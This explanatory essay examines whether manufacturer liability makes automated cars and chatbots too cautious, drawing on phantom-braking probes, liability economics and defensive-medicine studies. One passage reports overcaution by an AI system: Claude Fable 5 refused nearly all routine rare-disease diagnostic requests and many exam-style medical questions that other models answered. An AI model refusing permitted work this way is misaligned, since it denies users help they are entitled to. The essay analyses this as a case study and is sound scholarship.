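# Whether manufacturer liability pushes automated systems toward excessive caution

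## What counts as too much caution, and who pays when an automated system fails?

Manufacturer liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm its product causes. When a person drives a car into someone, courts first consider whether the driver is liable. When software is driving, the company that made it can have to pay a larger share of the damages. A similar question about who pays arises for chatbots that answer medical questions. Courts and commentators have long defended manufacturer liability on the grounds that it encourages companies to make safer products. The opposing worry is that a company that must pay for harm will make its system too cautious to be much use.

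### Two kinds of error

In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, closed a four-year investigation of Teslas that braked for no apparent reason. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars. Typically, a car using cruise control on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers pressed the accelerator and drove on, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions.

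The chatbot case comes from a test of Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released the same month. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model 1,122 lists of symptoms and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. It refused 1,115 of these requests, as well as 17.4% of a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the rare-disease cases and at most 0.4% of the exam questions. *HealMed* (2026) measured refusal rates between zero and 0.44% in four other commercial models, which suggests that chatbots don't generally refuse medical questions.

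Braking for a shadow and refusing a routine diagnostic question are both false alarms, because the system acts against a danger that isn't there. The opposite error is a missed hazard, where the danger is real and the system does nothing. Chatbots make this error too, and *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) presents one test of it.

Researchers gave models counterfactual medical evidence and checked 1,600 of the answers for refusals. They found none, even when the question was potentially hazardous.

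The best-documented case of a missed hazard on the road is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's engineers had programmed their test car to withhold braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. According to the US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within Uber's braking limits, and the pause took up one of those seconds. The investigators gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. Still, Uber had deliberately accepted slower reactions to real danger in order to reduce false alarms.

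With a given set of sensors and software, reducing one of the two errors increases the other, because the software works from imperfect evidence. It estimates the probability that something ahead is an obstacle, or that a request is dangerous, and engineers choose the probability at which it acts. Lowering that threshold makes the system respond to more real obstacles, but also to more harmless things such as shadows.

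Better technology can reduce both needless braking and missed hazards by telling shadows from obstacles more reliably. Reports of sudden braking in Teslas fell after software updates in early 2022, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The drop could reflect better recognition or just a higher threshold for braking, and NHTSA gives no count of missed hazards that would settle the question. Missed hazards persist elsewhere. Automotive Fleet (2026) reported tests by the motoring organisation AAA in which three of four 2026 models failed to avoid a crash when another vehicle turned into their path.

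### When caution becomes excessive

Caution is excessive when the last increment of it does more harm than it prevents, counting everyone affected. Suppose a car meets 100 real obstacles and many shadows. Each missed obstacle does $20,000 of harm on average, and each time the car brakes for a shadow, it causes $50 of harm through discomfort and risk to the traffic behind.

| Braking threshold | Obstacles missed | False brakings | Harm prevented by this step | Cost of this step |
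|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 20 | – | – |
| Medium | 3 | 200 | $140,000 | $9,000 |
| Low | 2 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Going from the high setting to medium is clearly worth it, although the car brakes at nothing ten times as often. Going from medium to low is excessive, even though the low setting is still better overall than the high one, preventing $160,000 of harm for $49,000. A system can therefore be too cautious despite a good overall safety record, and many complaints about false alarms don't prove that it is.

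The answer also depends heavily on the $50 figure. The Tesla complaints involved no known collisions, but NHTSA has examined false automatic braking in heavy Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, with reports of 24 crashes or fires and 13 incidents involving injury. When a heavy truck stops without warning, much of the danger falls on other motorists, who never chose the truck or its software.

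The effects on them should be counted, along with those on the occupant who gets jolted and the pedestrian whom the braking might save. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* uses a narrower test, under which extra safety is excessive from the consumer's standpoint if consumers value it less than the rise in price. That test is reasonable for a kitchen appliance, but for a car it leaves out the pedestrian.

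The manufacturer's engineering costs also count, but compensation does not, because it only moves a loss from the victim to the company. Lawyers' time is a large and real cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) estimate that legal expenses average more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

### One crash under three rules

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at dusk when a cyclist crosses ahead. The software classifies her as probably a shadow, and the car hits her, causing her $200,000 in losses. A year earlier, the manufacturer had raised the braking threshold because owners were complaining that their cars braked for obstacles that weren't there.

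Under negligence, she recovers only from someone who took less care than the law requires. She might show, for example, that the manufacturer never tested the new threshold at dusk. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives the similar example of a company that tests automatic brakes only on dry roads and then faces a claim over a crash in the rain. If the company tested sensibly and nobody else was careless, she bears the $200,000 herself. Courts can also divide responsibility by percentage, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) calls comparative negligence. If she rode without lights and the court assigned her a quarter of the blame, a negligent manufacturer would owe $150,000.

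Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for the harm however carefully it tested the system, so the court need not decide whether the threshold was sensible. The company still has a reason to check, because it will also have to pay if the system injures another cyclist.

Product liability falls between the two because the cyclist must show a defect. If the car in her accident left the factory with prototype software by mistake, that is a manufacturing defect, and the company pays even if it took all possible care. If the company failed to tell owners that the system struggles with cyclists at dusk, she can allege a defective warning. Brookings observes that carmakers already err on the conservative side with warnings to limit this exposure, a small and inexpensive example of liability making companies more cautious.

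But her main complaint is about the design, and American courts mostly judge such claims with a risk-utility test, which asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger without making the product much less useful or adding too much to its cost. She will offer the old threshold as that alternative, and the company will answer that it caused phantom braking. In effect, the court has to decide whether the extra caution would have been excessive, and the injured cyclist will be present while the drivers whom the change spared sudden braking will not.

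Under the other main test, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and the test does not formally require that weighing of costs and benefits. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) uses a version of this test for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes the defect unless the company rebuts it. A company can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Compensation covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so someone who merely gets no answer from a chatbot has no claim under these rules.

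The term "strict liability" can mislead in this field. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American product liability began as a way to compensate victims so that they would not have to prove negligence, but has since moved back toward negligence for design and warning defects. Predictions about how companies behave under pure strict liability may therefore apply poorly to a dispute over a braking threshold. How well the law fits AI agents is even less settled, though an essay in Lawfare argues that existing negligence and product liability law can handle them with targeted adjustments.

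### Who answers at each level of automation

Whom the cyclist sues first depends on how much of the driving the human had handed over to the system. Engineers grade this from Level 0 to Level 5. The current debate centers on three of these levels, which divide the driving between human and system as follows.

| Level | The human's task | Who normally answers for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Supervise all the time | The driver, and the manufacturer if a defect contributed |
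| 3 | May look away, must take over when asked | Increasingly the manufacturer while the system drives; the driver after ignoring a request to take over |
| 4 | None, within set conditions | The company that makes or runs the system, or the owner where the law says so |

Who normally pays varies a lot by country. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) notes that Britain's Highway Code tells users they are not responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives in a valid situation. German law combines the driver's negligence, the owner's strict liability and the manufacturer's product liability with insurance, according to Bergmann (2026) in *Autonomous Vehicles*. An insurer may therefore pay the cyclist in full, while the manufacturer pays nothing unless the insurer recovers the money from it. In the United States, courts settle such claims case by case under general tort or contract law, according to *Criminal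 Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

The handover from car to driver at Level 3 is an obvious subject for litigation. If the driver takes over too late, the injured cyclist can argue that the car should have given more warning. The manufacturer can reply that a longer warning would require expensive sensors and hardly help. Both arguments again apply the risk-utility test, this time to the length of the warning.

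### Telling liability apart from its rivals

A system may be cautious for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Its sensors may be poor, or its training may have taught it to refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Developers also face three outside pressures besides liability to victims.

Regulators can act without an injured claimant. They can withhold a permit or press for a recall, which for driving software usually means an over-the-air update. NHTSA investigated Tesla's phantom braking for four years without finding a collision, so regulatory pressure can discourage false alarms as well as missed hazards.

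Criminal law punishes offenders instead of compensating victims, so an engineer or executive may worry about prosecution even when an insurer would cover every civil claim.

A manufacturer's reputation for safety affects its sales. Polinsky and Shavell recount that Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated on their own, although there may have been no mechanical fault. Customers can therefore punish a manufacturer for a danger that is only imagined. They protect strangers much less reliably, since the person a car hits is usually not the person who bought it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability should get credit only for the safety it adds to what markets and regulation already provide, and that this addition is often small for widely sold products. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defend products liability in a reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability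 Law*, so the point remains in dispute.

To show that liability made a system more cautious, a researcher would first have to show that the developer moved the threshold, which requires counting both false alarms and missed hazards. If false alarms rise while missed hazards fall, someone has probably chosen more caution, but if both rise, the technology has probably got worse.

The next step is to find cases where liability changes but the other pressures don't. A state might change its rules when its neighbours do not, or a carmaker might promise to pay for crashes in one market and sell the same car without that promise in another. Internal records showing that lawyers asked for a lower threshold would be more direct evidence. Timing can also help identify the cause. Part of Tesla's complaint data coincided with its 2021 move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which suggests that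 sensing played a role.

A general fear of medical lawsuits does not by itself explain the Fable 5 refusals, because it should also have affected Anthropic's earlier models, which answered the same questions. The change could still reflect a new legal judgement inside the company, but Okonkwo and colleagues measured behaviour from outside and could not identify the cause.

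## When should liability be expected to produce too much caution?

Economists' standard answer, in its simplest form, is that liability does not make companies too careful. But that answer rests on an assumption about who bears the burden of being careful, and the assumption often fails for automated cars and chatbots.

### The standard model of care

Suppose a company spends x on care, meaning anything that makes an accident less likely, such as better sensors or more testing. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm H. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)H, and the efficient level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. At x*, the last dollar of care prevents a dollar of expected harm, so −p′(x*)H = 1. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, explains why strict liability and a correctly set negligence rule both lead a company to choose x*, a result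 that goes back to a 1973 paper by J. P. Brown.

The table uses invented figures for a company whose car might hit the cyclist from the earlier example and cause her $200,000 in losses.

| Care per car | Chance of a crash | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm | Company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.15% | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $50 | 0.09% | $180 | $230 | $230 |
| $100 | 0.05% | $100 | $200 | $100 |
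| $150 | 0.04% | $80 | $230 | $150 |

The efficient level is $100, since another $50 of care would prevent only $20 of harm. Under strict liability the company pays for both the care and the harm, so its costs are the same as society's, shown in the fourth column, and it picks $100. Now suppose the rule is negligence and the courts require $100 of care. A company that spends less also pays for the harm, while one that spends $100 owes the cyclist nothing and has no reason to spend $150. Negligence is harder for courts to apply, because they have to work out x* and find out what the company did.

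Even at the efficient level, $100 of expected harm per car remains. Under strict liability, the company pays for it and tries to recover it in the price. Under negligence, the victims bear it, so the car is too cheap and the company sells too many.

Neither rule produces excessive caution here, because the company pays for all of its care. That assumption fits a testing budget, but it fits slow or hesitant driving poorly. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives driving speed as an example of care, and a human driver who slows down loses their own time. When a company's software slows a car down, the passengers and the drivers behind lose the time, while the company pays less in damages and may lose almost nothing from the delay.

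### The braking threshold

We can include those other people's costs by looking at a single decision to brake. Let p now be the car software's estimate of the probability that something ahead is a real hazard. If the car brakes and there is no hazard, the false alarm costs everyone affected a total of C. If the car drives on and the hazard is real, the crash costs L. For simplicity, we assume that braking always prevents the crash and that necessary braking costs nothing.

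Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and driving on has an expected cost of pL. The car should brake when the second is larger, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

A company deciding where to set the threshold has a financial reason to count only the costs that reach it. If it bears a share a of the crash loss and a share b of the false-alarm cost, its own best threshold is:

bC / (bC + aL)

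In this example, a crash causes a loss of $1,000,000 and a false alarm costs $2,000. The false alarm is a hard stop on a busy road, and its cost includes the chance of a rear-end collision. Both figures are chosen for illustration.

| Company's share of crash loss (a) | Company's share of false-alarm cost (b) | Threshold for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | Efficient |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2% | Efficient |
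| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02% | Too cautious |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% | Too cautious |
| 0.1 | 1 | About 2% | Too bold |

With a threshold of 0.02%, the car brakes for an object that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being real. Braking costs people about $2,000 and avoids an expected loss of $200. With a threshold of about 2%, the car drives on toward an object that has a 1.9% chance of being real, which saves about $2,000 but carries an expected loss of $19,000.

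Only the ratio of a to b affects the threshold. A company that pays a tenth of both costs will brake at the right moment, although its victims go mostly uncompensated. But it will spend too little on sensors, because better sensors reduce both kinds of error and the company gets only a tenth of the benefit.

How much extra false braking a low threshold causes depends on how well the car can tell objects apart. Lowering the threshold from 0.2% to 0.02% changes the car's behavior only toward objects whose estimated probability lies between those two figures. Software that can nearly always tell a shadow from a cyclist will put few objects in that range, so the same legal pressure should produce much more false braking in a car with poor sensing.

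The formula also applies to a chatbot, with refusing in place of braking. C is then the value of the answer that a harmless user doesn't get, and L is the harm from answering a dangerous request.

### Why false alarms can be cheap for the company

A false alarm can make a passenger late, force the driver behind to brake, or leave a patient without an answer from a chatbot, but most people affected never sue. Shavell points out that victims won't bring a suit that costs more than they have lost, even when the threat of suits would usefully change the company's behavior. Many of these people would have no legal claim anyway. The European directive, for example, would give none to the patient whose chatbot didn't answer.

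Customers can still penalize a company for false alarms by buying something else, but only for the part of the cost that falls on them. Suppose that $500 of the $2,000 cost of a needless stop falls on the car's occupants and $1,500 on the traffic behind. Customers who understand this would pay up to $500 to avoid each needless stop. The drivers behind would also benefit from a smoother car, but the company can't charge them for it. The company therefore bears only a quarter of the cost of a false alarm. If it also pays the full cost of crashes, its threshold falls to 0.05%, a quarter of the efficient level.

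The share a can also rise above 1. Under strict liability, damages should normally equal the harm, but Shavell notes that they should be higher when the company sometimes escapes paying. If only one victim in four collects from the company, quadruple damages make its expected payment equal the full harm. Punitive damages encourage too much caution when they exceed this correction.

Some people would deliberately raise *a* above 1. Robohub's *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars* (2016), an opinion piece by the self-driving-car consultant Brad Templeton, proposes temporarily doubling the damages when an automated car is at fault, to push companies to make their cars at least twice as safe as the average human driver. If a company already bore all the costs of both errors, the doubling would also halve its braking threshold and make it too cautious. Templeton says that fear of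 liability already makes most carmakers extremely safety-conscious, but he offers no data.

### Uncertain legal standards

Under the negligence rule in the first table, even enormous damages wouldn't make the company spend more than $100, because at $100 it owes nothing. That changes when the company can't be sure what a court will require. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986), the usual reference on this point, finds that uncertainty can produce either too much care or too little. The derivation is in an earlier working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

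Let F(x) be the probability that a court will find care of x insufficient, so that F falls as care rises. The company's expected cost is then x + F(x)p(x)H. Calfee and Craswell write the problem in terms of risk, but in terms of care, the effect on the company's costs of spending slightly more than x* is:

[1 − F(x*)] + F′(x*)p(x*)H

The first part is positive and discourages care, because the company may escape liability however careless it was and so doesn't get the full benefit of preventing accidents. The second part is negative, because F′ is negative, and it encourages care. A little more care reduces the chance that the company will have to pay at all, including for accidents that the extra care would not have prevented. If the second part is larger in magnitude, the company takes too much care.

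With the figures in the first table, the company can spend too much or too little on care, depending on how it expects a court to rule. Suppose it expects a court to find $50 of care insufficient 95% of the time, $100 insufficient 60% of the time and $150 insufficient only 5% of the time. Its expected cost is $160 if it spends $100, but $154 if it spends $150, so it overspends. If extra care hardly changes the court's decision, and the probabilities are instead 40%, 35% and 30%, its expected cost is $122 if it spends $50 and $135 if it spends $100, so it underspends.

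Liability is more likely to produce excessive care when a little more care noticeably improves the company's chances in court and a lot of harm remains even when the company is reasonably careful. The second condition is clearly true of driving. The first is harder to judge. It may be truer of things a jury can easily see, such as warnings and test records, than of a braking threshold in software, so some of the excess care might take the form of paperwork.

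In Calfee and Craswell's model, excessive care also requires that a negligent company pay for the whole accident. If it pays only for the extra harm its negligence caused, the second part of the expression disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little care. Calfee and Craswell also warn against the usual advice to multiply damages when wrongdoers often escape liability. When a negligent company pays for the whole accident, the right multiplier is always lower than the usual one, and it is below one if companies are already overcomplying.

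Companies can dislike vague law without becoming too cautious because of it. According to the abstract of *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, greater legal uncertainty leaves people worse off when larger departures from the law bring a higher chance of enforcement or a heavier sanction. A carmaker in that position could sincerely complain about unclear standards, but this would be weak evidence that its cars brake too often.

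### What pushes companies toward boldness

Several things reduce the share of crash losses that a company pays, most obviously making someone else responsible. A carmaker can require the driver to supervise, or state in the manual that the system isn't for use in snow, and then blame a driver who ignored the instruction. But courts often reject the defense that a user knowingly took on a risk, as Marchant and Lindor (2012) observe in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*. Even where courts accept it, the defense applies to the owner and perhaps the passengers, but not to people in the other car, who never agreed to the risk.

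Victims of real accidents also fail to sue, sometimes because they can't tell what caused the harm. This probably matters more for chatbots than for cars. A pedestrian knows a car hit her, but someone who took a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect it with the illness that followed.

Some companies can't pay for all the harm they cause. If a start-up has $5 million and its car causes $20 million of harm, it loses at most a quarter of what its victims do. Shavell calls such companies "judgment-proof" and concludes that they take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. Insurance can have a similar but milder effect. If insurers can observe how careful a company is and adjust its premium, the company keeps its incentive to be careful. If they can't, Shavell expects companies to buy partial cover and take somewhat less care than they should.

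Customers who dislike an overcautious product raise the company's share of the losses from false alarms. This effect should be strongest where customers bear most of the loss and notice it quickly, as when a chatbot refuses a harmless question. Car buyers will find it harder to learn in advance how often a car brakes for shadows. Customers who know about risks also pay less for a dangerous product. Shavell notes that if customers knew the risks perfectly, companies would have the right incentive to protect them without any liability.

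The combined effect of these forces isn't always obvious from one of them alone. Suppose crash victims recover only half their losses, because some don't sue and others share the blame, while the company bears a quarter of the cost of false alarms. Its threshold is then 0.1%, half the efficient level, so its cars are too cautious even though it underpays victims. Evidence that many injured people go uncompensated therefore can't show that liability is too weak to cause excessive caution.

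### The replacement problem

An automated car may prevent many crashes that a human driver would have caused. Its maker pays for the crashes the system causes but gets no payment from the people who would otherwise have been hurt. Liability can therefore discourage a company from replacing human drivers even when the replacement would save lives.

The shift in responsibility could be very large. Marchant and Lindor cite a US government survey of 5,471 crashes, in which the driver was the main cause of 5,096 and a problem with the vehicle was the main cause of 130. In the same proportions, a fleet that has 1,000 crashes a year with human drivers would have about 24 caused mainly by the vehicle. If automation cuts the total to 200 and the manufacturer is responsible for all of them, crashes fall by 800, but the number the manufacturer is responsible for rises from about 24 to 200.

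A manufacturer will want to argue in court that its cars are safer than human drivers. Marchant and Lindor expect this argument to fail when the design was clearly at fault, because the risk-utility test compares the car with a slightly better version of itself. After a crash, an expert can usually name an adjustment that would have prevented it. Its cost looks small compared with a death, even if nobody had thought of the adjustment beforehand. They conclude the manufacturer will "almost always" lose such a comparison.

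Marchant and Lindor's main example is General Motors' C/K pickup truck, which had its fuel tank outside the frame. The company argued in the 1990s that the truck was at least as safe overall as most vehicles, regardless of any added risk of fire in a side impact. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though companies don't always end up paying what a jury awards. Courts hearing claims about all-terrain vehicles have generally refused to let manufacturers compare the vehicles' risks with those of snowmobiles or motorcycles. Marchant and Lindor also cite research on "betrayal aversion", the anger people feel when a safety device itself causes harm.

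This is a plausible account of how trials go wrong, but it relies on selected cases about other products. When Marchant and Lindor wrote, autonomous vehicles were not yet on the market and there were no reported injury cases involving them. They also concede that a manufacturer's defense will be much stronger when the fault was hard to foresee or fix and came from a trade-off inherent in a safer design.

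Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020) extended the argument to crashes that someone else causes. An automated car can detect objects in all directions and react quickly, so an injured person can claim that it should have avoided almost any collision. They cite a motorcyclist who hit a General Motors self-driving car in San Francisco in December 2017. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, yet he sued and the company settled on undisclosed terms. Marchant and Bazzi expect fewer crashes overall, but think manufacturers' total liability might rise and predict larger and more frequent punitive awards.

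The replacement problem predicts late launches, high prices and narrow operating conditions much more directly than it predicts phantom braking. Once a car is on the road, making its manufacturer pay for every crash the car fails to avoid sets a at 1, which is right for the braking threshold if the company also bears the cost of false alarms. The distortion is in the earlier decision whether to sell the car at all. Marchant and Lindor fear that liability will prevent the autonomous vehicle from being developed.

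Hindsight in court could still affect the threshold. If injured people keep proving that one more adjustment would have prevented their injuries, and nobody sues over needless stops, manufacturers will tend to adjust their systems toward stopping more often.

Manufacturers might gain some of the benefit of preventing crashes by charging more for their cars. Robohub estimates that human-caused crashes cost drivers about 6 cents a mile in insurance premiums, or $720 a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. A buyer who no longer needed that cover could spend the money on an automated car. Marchant and Lindor accept that manufacturers can pass on some of their costs, but argue that consumers undervalue products that reduce future risks.

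### What the formal models contain

De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, analyze this route, which works through price. In their model, one manufacturer sells fully autonomous cars, while competing firms sell ordinary ones. Some drivers find careful driving more burdensome than others do. Buyers of autonomous cars no longer have to take care, and they pass liability to the manufacturer. Before setting a price, the manufacturer can invest in technology that makes accidents cheaper to prevent.

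The liability rule for human drivers strongly affects how much they would pay for an autonomous car. Suppose careful driving costs someone $300 a year in effort and still leaves $500 of expected harm to others. If drivers are strictly liable, that person would pay up to $800 a year for the car to avoid both the effort and the damages. If drivers are liable only for negligence, a careful driver never pays damages and would pay only up to $300. The manufacturer then can't charge for the accidents the car prevents, which is another form of the replacement problem.

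De Chiara and colleagues conclude that strict liability for both drivers and the manufacturer works best in their main model. Even then, the manufacturer invests too little when better technology would require a lower price to attract more buyers. Under negligence for both, it always invests too little. Negligence for drivers with strict liability for the manufacturer gives buyers even less reason to switch than negligence for both. American law somewhat resembles that combination, though less so for design defects.

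In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the manufacturer's care means upkeep, such as software updates and protection against hackers. The manufacturer pays for all of it, and the car never brakes unnecessarily. The model can therefore show liability discouraging investment or sales, but it can't show liability making a car drive too cautiously.

The same is true of *Automatorts* (Talley 2019), a preliminary draft that later papers cite as the work of Friedman and Talley. In its model, the designer chooses what share of possible road situations the car can handle. The car avoids every accident in those situations, but in the rest it behaves erratically and does nothing to prevent one. Covering more situations costs more but never causes false alarms.

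Talley finds that pure strict liability produces a form of excess. Victims know they will be fully compensated, so they take no precautions, and the designer responds by covering more situations than would be efficient if victims looked after themselves. This is overspending on engineering, though passengers might like the result. The excess disappears if careless victims lose their claim and damages are adjusted to reflect the cost of victims' own precautions. A negligence rule for the car's design also works with the same adjustment.

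*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) comes closest to discussing caution on the road. It simulates a lawmaker who sets standards of care, a manufacturer who chooses the quality of its cars' sensors, and human drivers who respond. As automated cars become more common, the manufacturer at first buys better sensors, and people take less care around automated cars than around other human drivers. Crashes and total costs still fall. Once automated cars make up more than half the traffic, the best legal rule is to hold them to a stricter standard than human drivers.

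Di and colleagues also say that most manufacturers program their cars very conservatively because they don't know how the law will punish them after an accident. As evidence, they cite only videos in which Californians comment on the slow driving of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. They warn that too much conservatism could hold up traffic. In their simulation, where care means sensor quality, making the manufacturer give more weight to crash losses improves both safety and welfare. But the simulation counts only the costs of precautions and crashes, not delay or needless braking, so it could not measure the harm to traffic they warn about.

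## What has liability done to caution in medicine and consumer products?

Theoretical models can show that liability might make a system too cautious, but finding out whether it does requires cases where liability changes and the other pressures don't. Such cases are rare for automated cars and chatbots, partly because a company tends to run the same software in places with very different laws. In medicine they have existed for decades, because American states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Researchers can check whether treatment changed more in a state after it changed its law than it did in states that hadn't.

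If hospital spending rises by 10% in states that limit liability and by 16% in the others, researchers can attribute the six-point difference to the limit. This assumes that spending would otherwise have risen at the same rate in both groups. Consumer products offer fewer such comparisons, though a sudden wave of lawsuits against one industry can provide a similar one.

### Defensive medicine

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order care mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. For example, they may order a scan for a disease that the patient almost certainly doesn't have, much as an automated car might brake for a shadow.

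The best-known attempt to measure liability's effect on medical caution is Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996). They used the records of elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program, who were treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Laws that directly limited liability, for example by capping damages, reduced hospital spending on these patients by 5 to 9%, while deaths and complications hardly changed.

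Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, adds that the extra treatment cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. That is a high price, although some of those patients may have lived much longer. The savings were larger among patients with the less severe form of heart disease, for whom the case for intensive treatment was probably weaker. The braking formula predicts the same pattern, since a change in legal pressure should change only borderline decisions.

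Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a sharper comparison in the US military. Active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base can't sue for malpractice, but their families can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital under contract. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes the study, which used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients on and off base, and used the families to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied places where a base hospital closed and its patients moved to hospitals they could sue.

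Both methods gave similar results. Patients who couldn't sue received roughly 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber saw no sign that these patients fared worse, but did not consider this conclusive. Civilian doctors might respond differently, because service members are healthier than most people and military doctors are more likely to be on salary, so an extra test may earn them nothing.

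### Studies that found little

Other researchers have looked for the same effect and found little evidence of it. Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, studied Texas, Georgia and South Carolina, which had raised the standard for suing emergency doctors from ordinary to gross negligence. This was a large change, and defensive medicine should be common among emergency doctors because they work quickly, with little information and easy access to scanners. The researchers compared scans, hospital admissions and charges with those in neighboring states. They detected no reduction in eight of nine comparisons, and the exception was a 3.6% fall in charges per visit in Georgia.

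*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), which was funded by a hospital association, reviews more than 100 findings. It concludes that caps on damages for pain and suffering have generally reduced the use of health care without harming patients. But it finds no clear effect on diagnostic testing, where Frakes and Gruber found the largest effect. In obstetrics, ten findings show a reduction in intensive procedures, ten show an increase and 30 show no detectable effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that failing to detect an effect doesn't show there was none, because comparisons between a few states are often imprecise.

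A plausible explanation for the increases is that liability can make doctors both order extra procedures and avoid risky ones, so reducing it can lead them to perform more of the risky ones. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* notes that these added procedures could offset any savings from fewer defensive tests. In a later study of the same military hospitals, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors performed more caesarean sections when patients couldn't sue.

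The military result may be stronger than the others because immunity removes the lawsuit altogether, while a cap on damages only makes it cheaper, mostly for an insurer. The emergency-room study doesn't fit this explanation well, since a gross negligence standard should have prevented most suits. Habit may be part of the answer, because doctors who have ordered scans for years, in hospitals set up to provide them, may keep ordering them after the legal reason is gone.

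### Why insured doctors worry about lawsuits

Nearly all of these doctors had malpractice insurance, and Kessler explains that premiums depend only weakly on a doctor's own record. A doctor therefore bears little of the damages. The doctor and patient also bear little of the cost of an extra test, because the patient's health insurance pays for it. In the braking formula, *a* and *b* are both small, and the result depends on which is smaller. Kessler thinks defensive medicine probably wouldn't matter much if health insurance didn't shield doctors and patients from the cost of the tests.

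Insurance doesn't cover the time and distress of defending a case. Kessler estimates that reducing the burden of legal defense by a quarter would cut treatment intensity for elderly heart patients by about 6%, with no increase in bad outcomes. Doctors who have faced a claim, especially a recent one, are also more likely to say that legal pressure has changed how they practice.

### When weaker liability was followed by more injuries

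*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that limiting liability harmed patients, which suggests that liability does more than produce waste. According to a review of the earlier working paper in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the study compared five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina) with 26 states that did not. After the caps, reported preventable injuries to hospital patients in the five states rose by 10 to 15%.

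This is good evidence that the threat of lawsuits had been making hospitals safer, though it has weaknesses. The injury counts come from billing records, which miss many cases, and something else may have changed in those states at the same time. The result is supported by the fact that the increase in injuries appeared across the states and across different kinds of injury. The increase built up gradually and did not show up in deaths, so Kessler and McClellan, who measured deaths and heart complications within a year, could easily have missed a change like this.

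Both this study and the one of emergency departments included Texas, Georgia and South Carolina, where weaker liability was associated with more preventable injuries and no detectable fall in scans. The comparison is loose because the two studies covered different patients and somewhat different laws. Still, it suggests that the number of tests a hospital orders doesn't show how much liability affects its care. Some of the care that liability encourages is ordinary attentiveness, which places no burden on patients.

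### What manufacturers did

A manufacturer can respond to liability by changing the product. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. At low and moderate liability costs, companies with higher costs did more research, but at very high costs they did less. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15%.

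The link was stronger for research into products than for research into manufacturing processes. In Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo take this as a sign that companies were redesigning products to be safer. That is reasonable, but the study compares different companies over a few years in the early 1980s, so companies with novel products may have had both larger research budgets and higher insurance premiums.

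The clearest case of liability going too far involves jaw implants. Vitek, the leading American maker, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and that DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

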